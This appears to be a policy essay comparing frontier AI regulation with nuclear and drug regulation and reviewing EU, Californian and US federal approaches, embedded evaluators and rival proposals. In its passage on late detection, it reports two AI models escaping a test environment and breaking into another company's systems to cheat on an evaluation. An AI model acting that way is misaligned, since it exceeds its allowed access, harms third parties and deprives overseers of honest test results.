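Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to start with principles and become more specific. They acknowledge that American nuclear regulation went the other way. The Atomic Energy Commission, and from 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued detailed engineering requirements. Designers had to show that a reactor could survive specified accidents, especially the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. One 1970s rule required emergency cooling to keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F.

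In 1975, a study for the NRC estimated the probability of many sequences of failures and found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks. Four years later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted.

The NRC first reacted by adding more requirements, then gradually changed direction. In 1986 it adopted a general safety goal, under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Its 1991 maintenance rule let plants set performance goals for important equipment and required them to act if the equipment fell short. In 1995 the NRC committed to using probabilistic risk estimates more widely, and by 2000 it was using risk and measured performance to decide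 where to focus inspections. Schuett and colleagues say the NRC changed direction because its requirements had failed to prevent major accidents, yet many people considered them too burdensome. Many of the old requirements remained in force.

The latest step is Part 53, a licensing framework meant to suit any reactor technology. In 2019, Congress ordered the NRC to write such a framework by the end of 2027. The NRC proposed it in October 2024 and issued the final rule in 2026. Applicants can choose Part 53 or the older routes. Part 53 gives designers more freedom over how a reactor performs its safety functions if they support their choices with a systematic risk assessment. It still sets numerical limits on radiation doses.

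Schuett and colleagues note an important flaw in the comparison between nuclear and AI regulation. The US military developed nuclear technology first, so early regulators knew more than industry did, whereas AI developers know more than their regulators. This helps explain why nuclear regulation could start with rules.

The later move towards principles is an equally poor match. The NRC relaxed its prescriptions after engineers learned to estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, using data from about 100 broadly similar reactors. It could let plants choose their methods because it had a reasonable way to measure the results. The 2024 proposal, by contrast, recommends principles because nobody understands the risks well. AI regulators have no comparable failure data, so they could not simply copy the modern NRC.

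### From a principle to rules: American medicines

Drug approval in the United States is closer to the order that Schuett and colleagues recommend. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the country, Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. They had to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The statute did not say what made an investigation adequate.

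The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this broad test for several years before defining it in detail. From 1966, it had expert panels review thousands of older products, many of which had little good evidence behind them. A court struck down the FDA's first detailed regulation in January 1970 because the agency had not invited public comment, and the FDA reissued it that May. The regulation required a study to have a clear objective, a suitable way of selecting patients and assigning them to groups, precautions against bias, and a comparison with a control. The Supreme Court accepted the regulation in 1973.

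Eight years passed between the principle and the detailed regulation. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug throughout that time, so companies bore much of the burden of not knowing what the statute required. The science was also ready, since researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s. The FDA's detailed requirements covered how to prove that a drug worked and let companies decide what kind of drug to develop. An AI regulator could likewise specify what counts as good evidence of safety before it knows which safeguards to require.

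Growing knowledge made drug regulation more specific and nuclear regulation less so. The FDA had a reliable method that it could require of everyone, while the NRC could measure results and so could be less strict about methods. AI regulators do not yet have a reliable method or a way to measure results. A controlled trial tests a drug for a particular condition, and the same trial design works for the next drug. Neither is true of general-purpose AI, and its worst effects may be too rare or too dangerous to produce in a trial.

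## How the frontier AI laws and proposals of 2024 to 2026 compare

The European Union and California have both passed laws on frontier AI, although there is still no reliable way to measure how dangerous a system is. Both laws cover testing for dangerous capabilities, and Schuett and colleagues thought lawmakers should describe such testing only in abstract terms for now. The EU requires developers to test well and lets officials judge whether they did. California requires large developers to publish a testing policy and follow it, but mostly lets them decide what the policy contains.

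### Testing under EU law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

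This is less like a rule than it looks, because companies still have a lot of choice. Few standardised protocols existed when the Act passed in 2024, and the state of the art changes with the science. Most of the detail is in the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. They describe the chapter as one way to comply with part of the Act, in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

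A company that signs the Code writes its own safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The Code limits how weak that framework can be. Its measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless the company can conclusively rule out the risk with a less advanced method.

The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and the versions with the fewest safeguards. That should make it harder for a company to pass by testing badly. A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second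 exemption could matter a lot while few organisations can do this testing.

Signing the Code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

The EU can make the duty more specific without amending the Act, either by revising the Code or by having the Commission request a European "harmonised standard". Companies that follow the standard would be presumed to comply, which is not the case for companies that follow the Code. This is close to the gradual tightening that the 2024 proposal recommends, although Article 55 sets no date for the standard.

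Companies have had to comply since August 2025, but enforcement was due to start a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Amendments in 2026 postponed requirements for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), but enforcement of the duties on advanced models went ahead.

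### Testing under California law

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 without that duty of care.

SB 53 applies its main requirements to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to a list of subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe. The Act does not set the thresholds or choose the tests. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and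 disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to involve any.

The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. By comparison, the maximum EU fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million. A company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Only the legislature can impose stricter testing requirements, because the Act does not let an agency add them by regulation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions every year.

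In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a long guide to implementing SB 53. The guide defends the law as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they legislate too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better laws later. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

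SB 53 is weaker on checking what companies do. It requires them to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protects whistleblowers, but no agency has a routine power to test models. Singer and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices California still faces, which suggests that even sympathetic experts don't think the Act has settled how specific its requirements should be.

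### The voluntary federal commitment

The United States has no federal equivalent of either law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of fixing problems.

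These are principles in the sense that Schuett and colleagues use, but no official judges whether a company has met them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and remains opposed to federal legislation. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, but he didn't mention the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues companies for breaking public promises. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, with questions left to answer, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

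The three regimes differ most in how they would treat a developer that tests badly:

| What the developer does | EU | California | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no written testing policy | Must show the Commission that its testing is adequate anyway | Breaks the law | Faces no legal penalty |
| Promises thorough tests, then skips them | Risks a fine or restrictions on the model | Risks a penalty for breaking its own framework | Its auditor can tell the board |
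| Promises weak tests and runs them | The AI Office can object that they fall short of the state of the art | Probably complies, if its disclosures are honest | Its auditor can tell the board |

A developer could realistically be honest and still have a weak policy, because nobody agrees on what a strong one would contain. Only the EU has authorized officials to tell such a developer that its tests are not good enough.

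### Who oversees developers now

That authority is only useful if the AI Office has people who can recognise a bad test. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If they were divided evenly among ten developers, each developer would have fewer than four, close to the three who worked permanently on Northern Rock. The unit can bring in outside experts, but developers hire from the same small pool.

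The AI Office has started to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

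Even with these powers, the AI Office may learn about problems late. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The complaint is slightly unfair because the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. But a request for documents would probably not have revealed the danger in time, while someone working inside OpenAI might have noticed it.

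Two developers have since given outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

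The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. The on-site regulators that Schuett and colleagues imagined would have a legal right to be there, and the power to demand information and correct problems they found. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It can publish a critical report but cannot order the company to delay a release.

The evaluators do more to fulfill the proposal's separate recommendation that independent third parties test systems and check companies' claims. They may also do this better than officials would, since outside evaluators have often had to work with much less access. A government could bring these arrangements closer to supervision by making access compulsory and requiring evaluators to send unredacted findings to a regulator that can act on them.

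### Rival proposals

Most of the other proposals argue for their own approach to regulating frontier AI and don't reply directly to the 2024 paper. The closest to a sequel is *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), which proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the UK. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman all work at GovAI, and Anderljung also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

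The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) is better evidence that the idea appeals to others. The institute, a British policy organisation, consulted people from industry, academia and civil society. The paper recommends a principles-based bill that leaves thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to expert bodies, because safety practices are changing too fast for these details to be set in statute.

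However, the institute does not want the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) to become a regulator, because companies might trust it less. At the time, the government had allocated £400 million to the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade and £10 million to build up existing regulators' capabilities. The UK could therefore end up with most of its expertise in a body without powers, whereas Schuett and colleagues want the regulator itself to have that expertise.

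Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies, not particular models or uses. A law could apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research passes a set amount. Their main example of the problem with regulating by model is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took too little computing power to train for SB 1047 to have covered it. They also point out that some risks, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system, don't come from the properties of any one model.

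The argument for regulating companies as a whole leaves open how strict the requirements should be, so it is compatible with either rules or principles. It does support supervising a company's overall conduct, as the 2024 proposal suggested. SB 53 partly follows this approach, since it combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) also proposes that private bodies do much of the regulating. Governments would authorise several competing organisations to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition would show which approach works. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes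 safeguards against this, but the government would need a lot of expertise to tell an efficient certifier from a lax one, and regulators are short of that expertise.

Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue more generally in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed prescriptions. They favour management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to identify its risks, plan how to control them and monitor the results. Such a law can specify the process in detail while leaving the choice of safeguards open. "Management-based" describes both the EU Code and SB 53 better than "principles-based" does. Coglianese and Crum's approach depends on capable oversight as much as that of Schuett and colleagues.

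Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants more rules. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers should not set their own standards and that a federal agency should be able to penalise them. ARI also wants a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a model, partly because federal officials intervened in June 2026 to limit the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and does not want the consequences for companies to depend on politics.

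This is a good argument for rules about official powers, which the 2024 proposal barely discusses. A statute can specify who may stop a release, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal, even if nobody can specify which safeguards make a model safe. ARI also wants clear safety standards, which are harder to write.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also combines principles and rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. It also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is a blunt rule, much like a cap on computing power, while the assessments would still depend on expert judgement.

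### Capture, vague duties and self-written duties

Close oversight can lead to regulatory capture, where officials come to serve the companies they regulate. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that supervisors exercise real power, sometimes with limited accountability. The small number of experts increases the risk of capture. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, while Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Even if none of them did anything wrong, officials may still think about who their next employer will be.

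Companies can also capture a rules-based system by influencing how the rules are drafted, and a bad rule can stay in force for years. Governments know some ways to limit capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has long restricted how many years its resident inspectors can spend at one plant. Publishing evaluators' findings would also help, because outsiders could see when a regulator had ignored them. These measures would probably reduce capture but not eliminate it, and the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI need them more than a public regulator would.

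Vague duties also leave companies unsure what "state of the art" testing means, and the AI Office may struggle to defend a large fine if respected experts disagree about it. Supporters can point to the Code, which gives companies a fairly detailed way to comply while leaving the legal duty broad enough to cover new methods. That seems a reasonable compromise for companies that can afford lawyers and testing teams. It works less well if the AI Office never discloses which tests it found inadequate, because neither developers nor courts would learn what the duty means.

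The objection to self-written duties is more serious. Under SB 53, a cautious developer that promises a lot takes on more legal risk than a careless one that promises little. According to ARI, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it.

Defenders of SB 53 can answer that a published promise is at least enforceable while it lasts, and that a company must publicly explain why it is weakening one. Lawmakers can also learn from the disclosures which practices are common enough to require of everyone. The 2024 proposal would also let developers choose their own methods, but a regulator could reject a poor choice. California could close much of the gap between the two by giving an agency that power, or by setting a minimum standard for testing once the evidence supports one. SB 53's annual review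 covers the Act's definitions, not the quality of developers' frameworks, so the legislature would have to assess the frameworks itself.
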